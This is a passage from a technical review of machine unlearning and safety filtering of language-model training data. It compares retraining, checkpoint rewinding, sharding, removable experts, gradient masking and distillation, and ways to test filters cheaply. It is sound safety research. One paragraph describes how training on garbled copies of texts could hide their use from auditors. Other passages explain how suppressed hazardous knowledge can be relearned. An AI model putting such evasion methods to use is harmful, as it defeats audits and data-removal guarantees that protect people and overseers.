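In their example, a developer wants to remove two circles and a star from a dataset of simple shapes. Several other circles remain, but fewer stars. A model retrained without the three shapes still classifies the two removed circles correctly, because it learned about circles from the others, but it misclassifies the removed star. To remove the concepts, the developer would have to take out every circle and star.

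A memorisation score measures how much the model's answer on an example depends on having trained on it:

score = Pr[correct if trained on it] − Pr[correct if not]

If those chances were 95% and 94% for a circle, the score would be 0.01, and untraining the circle would change almost nothing. If they were 95% and 20% for the star, the score would be 0.75. Similarly, removing twenty papers about a pathogen from a dataset of two thousand may leave the model's knowledge of it intact. That is a good result if the papers were removed because their writers withdrew permission, but a failure if a safety team wanted the model not to know the subject.

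Stating clearly which retrained model a method should match matters more than the choice of words. But the two papers also differ on substance. Yoon and colleagues think that removing a concept depends on a policy, since someone has to decide whether "bomb-making" covers only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of chemistry. Triantafillou and colleagues define removal in terms of data, though they concede that developers often can't list all of F_full and that some general abilities have no such set.

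A safety filter falls between these positions. It removes a definite list of documents, but that list is meant to capture F_full and may miss part of it, so even complete untraining can fall short of unlearning.

### What a model can produce without having seen it

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that even exact removal by retraining, which some treat as the gold standard, doesn't stop a model from producing content similar to what was removed. A model might generate a deleted phone number from what it has learned about other numbers. It might also infer someone's health condition without training on any data about that person, if it has learned about similar people and a user supplies a few personal details. Removing more data makes such outputs less likely, but there is no obvious place to stop. Keeping Spider-Man out of an image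 generator, for example, could lead to removing images of comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how often models still reproduce exact wording after being retrained without it. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then looked for 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly when given the first half, and found about 152,000 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They deleted these passages from the data and retrained from random weights.

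When the researchers deleted only exact copies, the retrained models still completed up to 40% of the passages word for word. The strictest filter also deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, but the models still completed about 1% of them. Every completed passage that the researchers looked up had near-copies elsewhere in the original data. As the filters got stricter, the passages the models could still complete were increasingly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The models had not composed anything original, so these results are mostly a warning about how developers define a copy.

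A dishonest developer could exploit that weakness. Liu and colleagues took recent texts, made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each by replacing some tokens with random ones, and fine-tuned existing models on them. With about half the tokens replaced, even a model with 500 million parameters could reproduce the original exactly. An auditor who searched the training data for long matching phrases would have found none. Anyone who claims that a model never saw F therefore needs to define F to include excerpts and altered copies of its documents.

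### Deletion orders and privacy law

In some cases, whether a company can legally keep a model depends on the data used to develop it. Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, settled US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accusations that it had misled users about facial recognition and about keeping their photos after they deactivated their accounts. According to Bloomberg Law's *Photo App Settles With FTC Over Data Used for Face Recognition* (2021), the company had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos. The FTC's order covers any model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the FTC had used similar wording in 2019 against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica.

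On an ordinary reading, "in part" includes a model made by continuing to train the old one, because it builds on the old weights. It may also include a new model that learned from the old one's outputs but never trained on the original data. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a tokenizer built from the data. A company under such an order would be safest retraining from random weights, or from a checkpoint that predates the data, without using the old model at any stage. These orders bind only the companies they name, so they don't create a general duty to retrain whenever a dataset changes.

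European privacy law puts more weight on what a model still contains. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but Bogen and colleagues describe its application to trained models as unsettled. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed part of the question in Opinion 28/2024, which treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the earlier breach should not make that operation unlawful. If the unlawfully trained model is not anonymous, regulators can order corrective measures, up to deleting the whole model where that is proportionate.

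Continued training or an unlearning method could in principle pass the anonymity test, but neither would satisfy the FTC's wording. Passing the test would still be difficult because it covers everyone whose data the model holds, not only the people in F, and the relearning experiments show how easily suppressed information can return.

Retraining for every request would be impractical as well. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, extendable to 90, while a large pretraining run can take months. Bogen and colleagues mention collecting requests and retraining periodically, and sharded training reduces how much of the model a developer has to retrain. Filtering the model's outputs would be quicker, but it wouldn't address a person's objection that the company used their data without consent.

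### Models that stop at a date

Some researchers need a model that knows nothing about events after a certain date. An economist testing whether a model could have forecast the 2008 financial crisis has to be sure that it never read about the crisis. A historian may want a model whose view of 1900 is not influenced by later events. The requirement in these cases is scientific rather than legal, because a leak invalidates the experiment.

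Even a small leak of the removed data can make a model look skilled at forecasting. If the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions about share prices were impossible to forecast, a model with no leaked data would get 50% right on average. A model that had memorized one answer in ten and guessed the rest would get 55%, which an investor could easily mistake for skill. Questioning the model about the removed data wouldn't reliably reveal the leak, because the model might favor the right answer without being able to state the event behind it. A record of the training data is better protection than any such test.

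Fine-tuning a current model on old newspapers fails this requirement because later events have already shaped its weights. Continued training meets it if the developer trains on text in order of date, since each checkpoint has then seen nothing later than its own cutoff. *TiC-LM* followed this order with eleven years of text. Its single run produced a model for every monthly cutoff, whereas each retrained model covered only one.

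Later knowledge can still get into the model in other ways. A scanned novel from 1890 may come with a modern introduction. Instruction tuning may use answers that people or other models wrote recently, and a tokenizer built from current text may have single tokens for names that nobody knew at the time. A strict cutoff has to apply to all of these. Early cutoffs also leave much less text to train on, so a historian may have to accept weaknesses like those of the Polish model trained from scratch.

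### Models trained only on openly licensed text

Companies usually promise to train only on openly licensed text as a matter of policy. US copyright law doesn't clearly require this, because training on protected works may be fair use, depending on the circumstances. A company that advertised the promise could still face legal consequences for breaking it, much as Everalbum's trouble began with what it told its users.

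A developer who continues training an existing model can say it was trained only on openly licensed text only if that was true of every earlier stage. A model that starts from ordinary web-trained weights doesn't meet this condition, even if all its later training uses openly licensed text. The developer can instead start from a model trained only on openly licensed text, provided that the first developer's records are accurate. If a source turns out to have carried the wrong licence, the developer has to return to a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on it or start again.

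Training only on licensed data doesn't guarantee that a model's outputs are free of copyright problems. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training pictures all had Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures include people's own photographs of the character, and a court might find the drawing too similar to Disney's.

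Retraining is also weaker evidence in a copyright case than it may seem. A company accused of copying an artist might retrain its model without the artist's work and show that the new model still produces similar pictures. Bogen and colleagues call it tempting but incorrect to conclude that the work was not the cause, since copies or imitations of it may remain in the data. If the new model's pictures looked different, that would not prove the work was the cause either, because two models trained on identical data can also respond differently to the same prompt.

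## Can the data be changed without repeating the whole run?

A developer can sometimes change the data without repeating the whole run, but the methods that come closest to retraining mostly require preparation before training. Rewinding to an old checkpoint is exact and takes little compute if the removed data entered training late. Splitting the data or the model into parts lets the developer discard only the parts that learned from the removed data. Distillation needs no preparation, but its most thorough version takes about as much compute as retraining.

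### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

To rewind, the developer loads a checkpoint saved before the model trained on any removed document, then repeats the rest of the run on the retained data with the original learning-rate schedule. Retraining from scratch could have produced the same model, because the first part of both runs would be identical. Rewinding therefore meets all four standards, including the claim that the model never saw F, without repeating the part of the run before the checkpoint.

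The difficulty is that developers usually shuffle their training data. If k documents have to go, the first of them appears on average after a fraction 1/(k + 1) of the run. With one document, that is halfway through, so rewinding saves half the computation. With nine documents it saves 10%, and with 99 only 1%. A safety filter removes far more than that. The strictest filter of O'Brien and colleagues took out 8.42% of the pretraining documents, so in a shuffled dataset the first one should turn up at about the twelfth document:

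1 / 0.0842 ≈ 11.9

A batch of 1,000 documents would contain about 84 that should be filtered out, so even the first training step would use some of them. The only clean checkpoint is then the random starting weights, and rewinding to it means retraining from scratch.

Rewinding saves a lot of training when the data entered only in a late stage. If every document that O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove had been in the annealing mixture, repeating that stage would have taken 9% of the training in a full run. A developer who worries that a source's licence may lapse can hold that source back until the last stage and keep the checkpoint from just before it. But late text can have a stronger effect on a model, as Tice and colleagues found with their examples of AI conduct, so the source may shape the model more until the developer removes it.

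### When the removed data were there throughout

A developer can also rewind partway, to a checkpoint that has already trained on some of F, and hope that repeating the later steps on the retained data removes most of F's influence. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) proves a guarantee for a version of this method in which the developer then adds random noise to every weight to hide any remaining difference. With enough noise, the result matches retraining in the sense of the guessing game, for a chosen ε and δ, provided that the retrained model gets the same noise.

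The proof requires a great deal of noise. When F is a small share of the dataset, the amount is proportional to

(1 + ηL)^T − (1 + ηL)^K

Here T is the number of steps in the original run, K is the number the developer repeats, η is the learning rate, and L, in this formula only, is a limit on how abruptly the gradient can change as the weights move. The noise reaches zero only with full retraining, when K equals T, and most of the reduction comes as K approaches T. With T = 1,000 and ηL = 0.01, repeating half the run lowers the noise by less than 1%, repeating 90% lowers it by 37%, and repeating 99% lowers it by about 91%. Because the noise also grows exponentially with the length of the run, the formula is unlikely to give a usable figure for a language model trained for 143,000 steps.

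Mu and Klabjan tested the method on two small networks, removing 1% to 2% of the data each time. One network classified photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female. They removed all the photographs of some people and ran a membership inference attack, scored so that 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The attack scored 0.60 against a model fine-tuned on the retained photographs, 0.56 after rewinding 7% to 10% of the run, 0.52 after rewinding about 37%, and 0.50 against a retrained model.

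Those scores suggest that partial rewinding hides F better than fine-tuning does. But the rewound models had noise in their weights and the fine-tuned one had none, so the noise may account for some of the difference. The noise also made the rewound models worse at classification, where they scored about 0.95 on the same kind of scale and the retrained model scored 0.98. The experiments used large batches, whereas the proof assumes that every step uses the whole dataset, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them. Even with noise added, a partly rewound model has still trained on F.

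### Twenty small models instead of one

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed limiting in advance how much of a system any one document can influence. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), works like this:

1. Divide the dataset at random into equal parts, called shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between them.
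3. Within each shard, add the data in slices and save a checkpoint before each new slice.
4. Combine the models' answers, for instance by majority vote.

To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the checkpoint saved before training on the document's slice.

Suppose a dataset of a million documents is split into 20 shards of 50,000. Removing one document means retraining one model, which is 5% of the work. Slicing reduces this by up to a third on average, to about 3.4% with 50 slices. If the developer collects K scattered removals and handles them together, the expected share of models to retrain is

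1 − (19/20)^K

With 20 shards and one model trained on each, 10 random removals would affect an average of 40% of the shards, 20 would affect 64% and 60 would affect 95%. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving retraining at about three removals per shard. A filter that took out 8.42% of the documents would remove about 4,200 from every shard, so the developer would have to retrain all 20 models.

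The measured savings were smaller than the best case because the researchers tested several removals at once. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, retraining was 4.63 times faster than starting again for 8 removals from a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 removals from a set of photographed house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on both. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, retraining was only 1.36 times faster for 39 removals, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, counting an answer as right if the correct category was among the system's top five guesses.

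Performance drops more on ImageNet because each model is trained on only a twentieth of a limited number of pictures per category. Starting every model from a shared, pretrained one reduced the drop. In a test with 10 shards of CIFAR-100, the same measure fell by less than a point and ordinary accuracy by about 4. But the shared model must also be free of the removed data, and for a language model most of the computation goes into that pretraining.

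Bourtoule and colleagues did not test language models, for which splitting the data looks less promising. Dividing the 550 billion training tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used among 20 models of the same size would give each about 4 tokens per parameter, compared with the common rule of thumb of 20. All 20 models would also have to run for every answer. Smaller models would ease both problems, but each would be less capable.

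The updated system has exactly the same probability distribution as one put through the whole sharded procedure without F, and its models were trained without F. It may still be less capable than a single model retrained on all the retained data. According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the exact guarantee also assumes that deletion requests don't depend on the trained models. People who request deletion because of what the system outputs about them would break that assumption, and the paper proposes a modified version of the procedure for such cases.

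Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest putting data that people are likely to withdraw into the same few shards. A safety team could go further and put all its dangerous biology in one shard. The other 19 models would then have trained on filtered data from the start, so the team could remove the biology without retraining.

### Separate experts for separate data

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a language model on this principle, but with removable parts inside a single network. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public web text. For each of seven other collections, including news, computer code and Reddit posts, they copied part of the network as a new expert. They trained that expert on 50 billion tokens from the collection and kept everything inherited from the public model frozen. Along with each expert, they trained its entry in the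 router, which assigns tokens to experts. A developer can withdraw a collection by deleting its expert and router entry.

Deletion costs nothing and needs no further training. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks. The remaining weights had never trained on the news collection, so a claim to that effect would be true. (An optional step complicates this slightly. It tunes the router on public documents chosen for their resemblance to each private collection, so those collections have some influence on which public text the router learns from.)

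The main results don't include a comparison with a model retrained on filtered data, but the design provides one. Deleting every expert leaves the public model, which was trained from scratch on filtered text. However, Shi and colleagues used a classifier to separate news from the public web text, and any article it missed was used to train the shared weights, so deleting experts doesn't remove its influence.

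The separation makes the model somewhat less capable. The table gives average scores for a smaller version with three extra experts for mathematics, code and educational text. The unrestricted models were trained on all the data together.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Separate experts | 47.8 |
| Unrestricted, same computation, half the data | 46.3 |
| Unrestricted, twice the computation, all the data | 51.5 |

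For the same training budget, the separate experts did slightly better. They scored 3.7 points below the unrestricted model that trained on all the data. That is a reasonable tradeoff for being able to withdraw a source, but it is larger than the small shortfall the paper describes. The model also takes more compute to run, since the full version uses 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters for each token, compared with 7 billion in the public model.

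### Confining a subject when the labels are imperfect

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) presents a design that can sometimes help with documents that nobody labelled, which experts trained in isolation can't do. One network trains on all the data, but the training software restricts updates from documents labelled as unwanted to a reserved part of the network. After training, the developer deletes that part and briefly trains the rest on retained data to repair the damage.

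The researchers tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They treated any story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland as unwanted, which covered a fifth of the data. When every unwanted story was labelled, filtering and retraining produced the model that best resisted relearning. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the unwanted capability than filtering did, even after further training on 64 of the unwanted stories. But gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and this effect grew as the researchers routed more data.

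Cloud and colleagues call their explanation absorption. Once the reserved part has learned about forests, it also helps predict unlabelled forest stories. The model then makes smaller errors on those stories, so the other weights learn less about the subject from them. With filtering, by contrast, every unwanted document that the filter misses trains the whole model.

In a larger test, with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed only 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine". At first, deleting the reserved part harmed performance on general text slightly more than on virology. After 32 steps of repair and a short attempt at relearning from two virology documents, the loss was 0.182 higher on virology and 0.032 higher on general text than before the deletion. The model didn't immediately regain the knowledge, but the test doesn't show how close this came to retraining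 because it didn't include a filtered model of the same size.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made that comparison with an improved version called selective gradient masking. It divides the weights into reserved and general ones and treats each document according to its label:

| Label | Weights used for the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | All | Reserved only |
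| Known to be harmless | General only | General only |
| Uncertain | All | All |

Training on harmless documents with the reserved weights switched off prepares the rest of the model to work without them. At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

They first trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the finished model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the general weights, whereas all of it would have with filtering. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This would be an advantage over filtering if the trend continued, but these models are far too small to show whether it would.

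The more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so they had natural errors. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with two models trained from scratch on filtered data. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general ability, the masked model was worse at predicting biology than either filtered-data model. Its general training was also less efficient. The paper gives the loss as 5% in one place and 6% in another.

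The researchers then trained each model on biology until it predicted the subject as well as an unfiltered model did. For comparison, they included a finished model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford also tested.

| Model | Biology tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered, then RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Gradient masking | 92 million |

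By this measure, masking removed the knowledge as thoroughly as filtered retraining did. Some of the masked model's resistance to relearning may reflect its slightly weaker general ability. When Shilov and colleagues adjusted for that, its later relearning looked much like the weakly filtered model's. Filtering's lead over RMU was also far larger here than the 1.5-fold lead Rathi and Radford found for document filtering, so these ratios depend heavily on the setup and may not carry over to other models.

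Gradient masking can't support a claim that the model never saw F. Unwanted documents trained the reserved weights, which then contributed to predictions on uncertain documents, and training on those predictions updated the general weights. F would therefore have affected the general weights even if every label had been right.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), the most recent work, extends the approach to several subjects at once. Its model, GRAM, has a general core and a separate module for each sensitive capability. The developer switches modules on or off for different users, and the paper reports that one GRAM model approximates five models trained separately on filtered data. In one setting, the sensitive data also updates the core, which makes the model better at the sensitive subjects but separates them less cleanly. If the approximation holds for large models,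 a developer could serve many kinds of user after a single run.

### Distilling a suppressed model into a new one

A developer whose finished model has the unwanted data spread all through it can no longer use any of these designs, but can still use distillation. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested how much the old weights matter. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone to represent the result of retraining without Korean.

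They then trained two students to reproduce the English model's predictions on both languages. One started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both came to match the English model almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained them on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model's weights learned it much faster than the English model did, while the other learned at about the English model's pace. So a model can behave almost exactly like one that lacks some knowledge and still hold that knowledge in its weights. Starting from random weights removed it.

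In practice there is no retrained model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used the old model as the teacher after applying an ordinary unlearning method, the kind whose effect a little further training can undo. The procedure has three steps:

1. Suppress the unwanted knowledge in the old model.
2. Create a student with random weights.
3. Train the student to match the suppressed model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text.

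The student learns to copy the teacher's behavior but picks up little of the knowledge that remains in the teacher without showing in that behavior. With all three unlearning methods tested, students were much more resistant to relearning than their teachers, and some came close to the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data.

A poor teacher limits its student. In a second task, the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. The best teacher got 80% of the wanted problems right and 1.3% of the unwanted ones. The teacher suppressed with RMU got 62% and 6.8%, and its student was also less resistant to relearning. *DUET* (2026) reports a similar problem with teachers suppressed by gradient ascent. Students that fully copied those teachers kept too much of the unwanted material and lost a good deal of general knowledge.

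Training a student from random weights is a full training run, so Lee and colleagues looked for a method that used less compute. They damaged the suppressed model's weights to destroy old knowledge, using Ash and Adams's shrink-and-perturb method, then repaired the damage with distillation. A setting called α controlled how much the old weights shrank, from not at all at 0 to completely at 1.

Larger values of α made the student more resistant to relearning but required more repair. At the strongest settings, the student was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% as many training steps.

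Lee and colleagues describe this as 60% to 80% of the compute of retraining, but they counted only steps. In distillation, every token also passes through the teacher, which adds about two operations per parameter to the usual six. If the steps process equal amounts of text and the teacher is the same size as the student, the figure rises to between 80% and 107%, so the method may save little or no compute.

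The saving in labels is clearer, because the unlearning step needed them for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to classify all of it. This matters when accurate labels are scarce, but much less when a classifier that needs little compute is good enough. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used under 1% of the training compute. Distillation makes most sense for a company that already planned to distil its model into a smaller one that costs less to run. Suppressing the unwanted knowledge first would then add little expense.

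The evidence for larger models is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version, with α = 0.25, to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The student resisted relearning better than the same model with unlearning alone. But its score on the MMLU exam questions fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods reached a similar balance between ability and resistance. The researchers attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model's original pretraining used. Their explanation is reasonable, but confirming it would take a much longer run.

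Distillation passes on the teacher's behavior as well as its abilities, including any unwanted behavior that the unlearning step missed. It also can't make the claim about F true. In the language experiment, the student trained on the Korean documents too, with the suppressed teacher's predictions as its targets. A developer could leave those documents out, but the student would still have learned from a model that had trained on them.

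### What has to be decided before the first run

Distillation is the only method that every developer with a finished model can use. The table lists what each method requires in advance and what removing data requires afterwards.

| Method | Needed in advance | Cost of a removal | Can say it never saw F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rewinding | F kept to a late stage, and a checkpoint from before it | The rest of the run | Yes |
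| Sharded training | Separate models from the start | Retraining every affected shard | Yes |
| Separate experts | F kept out of the shared model | None | Yes |
| Gradient masking | Reserved weights and labels from the start | None | No |
| Distillation | Nothing | Up to a full run or slightly more | No |

Keeping a checkpoint takes only storage space, so it makes sense to save one before each change of data. Separate experts can also be added to a model that has already been trained, provided that their data are new to it. Shi and colleagues added experts for mathematics and code to a model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The expanded model averaged 52.8 on their tests, compared with 49.8 for a version that continued ordinary training with the same amount of training computation. However, the expanded model needed 2.5 times as much computation to run. A developer with an existing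 model could therefore put each new sensitive source in its own expert, even if the older sources can no longer be separated.

Gradient masking and separate experts also require developers to set the boundaries of a subject before training. If a safety team reserves a module for virology and later decides that some of immunology is dangerous too, it will already have trained the general weights on the immunology papers. Deleting the module would leave most of the immunology knowledge in place, and the team would still have to choose between suppression, distillation and a new run.

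## How can a safety filter be tested and revised without retraining every time?

A developer can compare safety filters without a full training run for each one, either by training small models or by repeating only the annealing stage from a shared checkpoint. Both tests can show whether a filter damages general ability, but they are less reliable at showing whether it keeps dangerous knowledge out. If a finished model's filter was too strict, the developer can probably fix this by training the model a little further on the documents that were wrongly removed. If the filter was too loose, the developer usually can't fix this until the next model is trained from scratch.

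### The cost of comparing ten filters

Suppose a safety team has ten candidate filters, which differ in their blocklists or in how sure the classifier must be before it removes a document. Testing each with a full run costs ten runs. The team can instead pretrain one model, save a checkpoint before annealing, and repeat only the annealing stage with each filter:

cost in full runs = (1 − a) + Na

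Here N is the number of filters and a is the share of training tokens used for annealing. O'Brien and colleagues used 50 billion of their 550 billion tokens for annealing, so a is 1/11. The table also includes small models. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the tokens, needs 1% of the computation.

| Way of testing ten filters | Cost in full runs |
|---|---|
| Ten full runs | 10 |
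| One pretraining run, then ten annealing stages | 1.8 |
| Ten annealing stages from an existing checkpoint | 0.9 |
| Ten models a tenth of the size, from scratch | 0.1 |

The compute saving can be even larger. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens and then midtrained on 950 billion more. With those proportions, testing ten filters in midtraining would take about as much compute as 1.35 full training runs.

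Filtering the data takes much less computation and GPU time than training on them. The most computationally demanding filter in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.83% of one training run's computation, so ten like it would add about 8% of a run. Those percentages count only arithmetic, and the filter's share of hardware time was larger. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU hours, roughly a seventh of what Tice and colleagues needed for a full run of a similar model.

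A team that saves the classifier's score for each document can also try a new threshold without running the classifier again. Reflection AI stores classifier scores with its web documents so that it can later select documents in different ways.

### How well small models predict large ones

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, using 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds. Some of the datasets differed only in how strictly a quality filter selected documents. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model.

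Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset for the large model in about 80% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Each small model used about 2% of the large model's computation. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 of the choices were wrong. Some errors are unavoidable with this method, because one dataset can be better for small models and another for large ones. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of extrapolating from several model sizes, which should help with such cases, but none gave better decisions for the same computation.

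That 80% is probably too optimistic for safety filters. A small model can rank two datasets only if the difference between them is larger than the random variation between runs. Many of the 25 datasets came from different sources, whereas ten versions of a biology filter would leave mostly the same text. Even at full size, the four filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had levels of dangerous knowledge too similar to rank. Small models are better suited to rejecting a filter that does obvious damage than to choosing between two good ones.

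The proxy runs also can't be too small. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that changes in training data had similar effects on the largest model and on models up to 175 times smaller, but that models 370 times smaller were poor predictors. Reflection AI found little useful signal in models that used fewer than 500 million parameters per token. The ten small models in the cost table would each have about 690 million parameters, just above that level.

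### Learning rates and repeated text

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that training all the small models with the same settings, as a team would normally do for a fair comparison, can give the wrong answer. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web dataset and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original gave better results at one learning rate, and the other version did at a slightly higher one.

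Their explanation starts from the effect of one training step on the loss, which is approximately

change in loss = −ηg + ½η²c

Here η is the learning rate, g measures how well the step's direction suits the test text, and c measures how sharply the loss curves along that direction. Suppose dataset A has g = 1 and c = 10, while dataset B has g = 0.8 and c = 4. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0078. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.06, so the ranking reverses.

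The researchers recommend training the small models at a very low learning rate, where the second term hardly matters. They ranked 23 datasets using a 125-million-parameter model and again using a 1-billion-parameter model whose settings they had tuned for each dataset. When they lowered the small model's learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, the correlation between the two rankings rose above 0.95, where 1 means identical order. But a model trained at such a low rate learns little, so this method works for ranking datasets by general quality and probably not for measuring how much dangerous knowledge gets through the filter.

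Repeated text can also make tests on small models misleading. After filtering, a developer may have to repeat retained documents to fill the training budget, as O'Brien and colleagues did. A small model trains on fewer tokens and might not repeat any documents, so the test would miss any harm from repetition. Reflection AI prevents this by shrinking the dataset in proportion to the training run, so that models of every size make about the same number of passes over each source.

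Even with that correction, the best filter strictness changed with model size. Reflection AI sorted English web text into 20 quality tiers and tested how many to keep. The smallest models did best with the top three tiers and the largest with the top six. For the final model, which trained for much longer than any of these, the company kept nine. This filter was for quality, not safety, but the results suggest that tests on small models can understate how much a strict filter hurts a full-size model.

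### Measuring danger in a model that knows very little

A small model may never learn the dangerous material. It might then score near 25% on WMDP-Bio with or without a filter, so a useless filter would look effective.

Measuring the probability a small model gives the correct answer, instead of counting its right answers, can help detect differences between filters. Suppose the model gives the correct option a probability of 20% after one filter and 24% after another, while a wrong option gets 30% both times. Its accuracy is the same, but the probabilities show that the second model learned more. When Magnusson and colleagues switched to such a measure for two programming tests, the small models' results identified the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, up from hardly better than chance. The change didn't help with two mathematics tests, so a safety team should first check that the measure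 can distinguish an unfiltered model from a filtered one.

Rathi and Radford used a measure of this kind when they compared losses on medical text. Their slowdown is closely related to the quantity Reflection AI uses to judge changes to its training data:

compute efficiency = computation the baseline needs for the same loss / computation used

A compute efficiency above 1 means the change makes training more efficient, and Reflection AI treats differences of less than 5% as noise. Slowdown is the inverse of compute efficiency, so the 30-fold slowdown that Rathi and Radford found on medical text with document filtering is a compute efficiency of 1/30. A team could calculate each filter's compute efficiency on ordinary text and on dangerous text, across several model sizes. A good filter would stay close to 1 on ordinary text and fall far below 1 on dangerous text.

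Testing only the classifier would take less compute than training any model, but the evidence is mixed on whether the results carry over to trained models. Chen and colleagues found that a classifier's score on artificial documents didn't predict what a model would learn from the filtered data. Reflection AI found that the ranking of its quality classifiers in direct tests carried over to trained models. One of those tests used a sample of ordinary web documents, which may explain the better result. For a safety filter, it makes sense to use real documents from the dataset and to treat the result only as a first screen.

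### Annealing runs from a shared checkpoint

An annealing test uses a full-size model, which already has abilities that a small one lacks. Ai2, which develops the open OLMo models, uses short versions called microanneals. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes 19 of them for choosing mathematics data. Together they used 130 billion tokens, less than three full annealing stages of 50 billion tokens each. While choosing the data, the developers looked at results on only 200 of the 1,319 problems in one mathematics test. A safety team should hold back some of its test questions in the same way, or its filter may work mainly on the test.

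Each test needs a control, because further training changes a model whatever the data. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares each microanneal with one on 10 billion tokens of ordinary web text. It also uses full annealing stages of 100 billion tokens to test how the chosen sources work together. *KletterMix* (2026) describes five runs of about 12 billion tokens each, all starting from the same 7-billion-parameter checkpoint with the same settings and a fresh optimizer. Only the share of one dataset changed between runs. For a safety filter, the control would be an annealing run on the unfiltered mixture.

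These short runs work best for changes that affect a large part of the data. Reflection AI gives a new source half of the tokens in its midtraining tests, which makes the source's effect easier to detect. A revised filter may change far less of the data. In the annealing data of O'Brien and colleagues, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the blocklist and classifier together removed 4.96%. A microanneal could easily miss the effect of that 4.4% of documents, so choosing between similar filters may require running the whole annealing stage with more than one seed.

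An annealing test that starts from an unfiltered checkpoint can show that a filter harms general ability. Because the checkpoint was already trained on data about the dangerous topic, the test can't show whether a model trained with the filter throughout would lack that knowledge.

A checkpoint from a model filtered since the start of pretraining is more useful because it lacks most of the dangerous knowledge, so a rise in the score shows what the new filter lets through. *Deep Ignorance* found no detectable increase in dangerous knowledge when models pretrained with the strict filter used the looser two-step filter in annealing, even though it let more documents through.

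A team with such a checkpoint could screen ten filters with small models, run full annealing stages for the best three, and do a full run with the best of those. Filtering would take the equivalent of 0.08 full runs, the small models 0.1, the annealing stages 0.27 and the final run 1, or about 1.45 in total. The final run is still necessary because neither the small models nor the annealing stages show how long a full-size model trained with the new filter would resist relearning.

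### Loosening a filter and tightening it

Once the team has chosen a new filter, it has to decide what to do with the model it already has. Let F_old be the documents the old filter removed and F_new those the new one removes. The revision creates two groups:

documents to return: F_old \ F_new

documents to take out: F_new \ F_old

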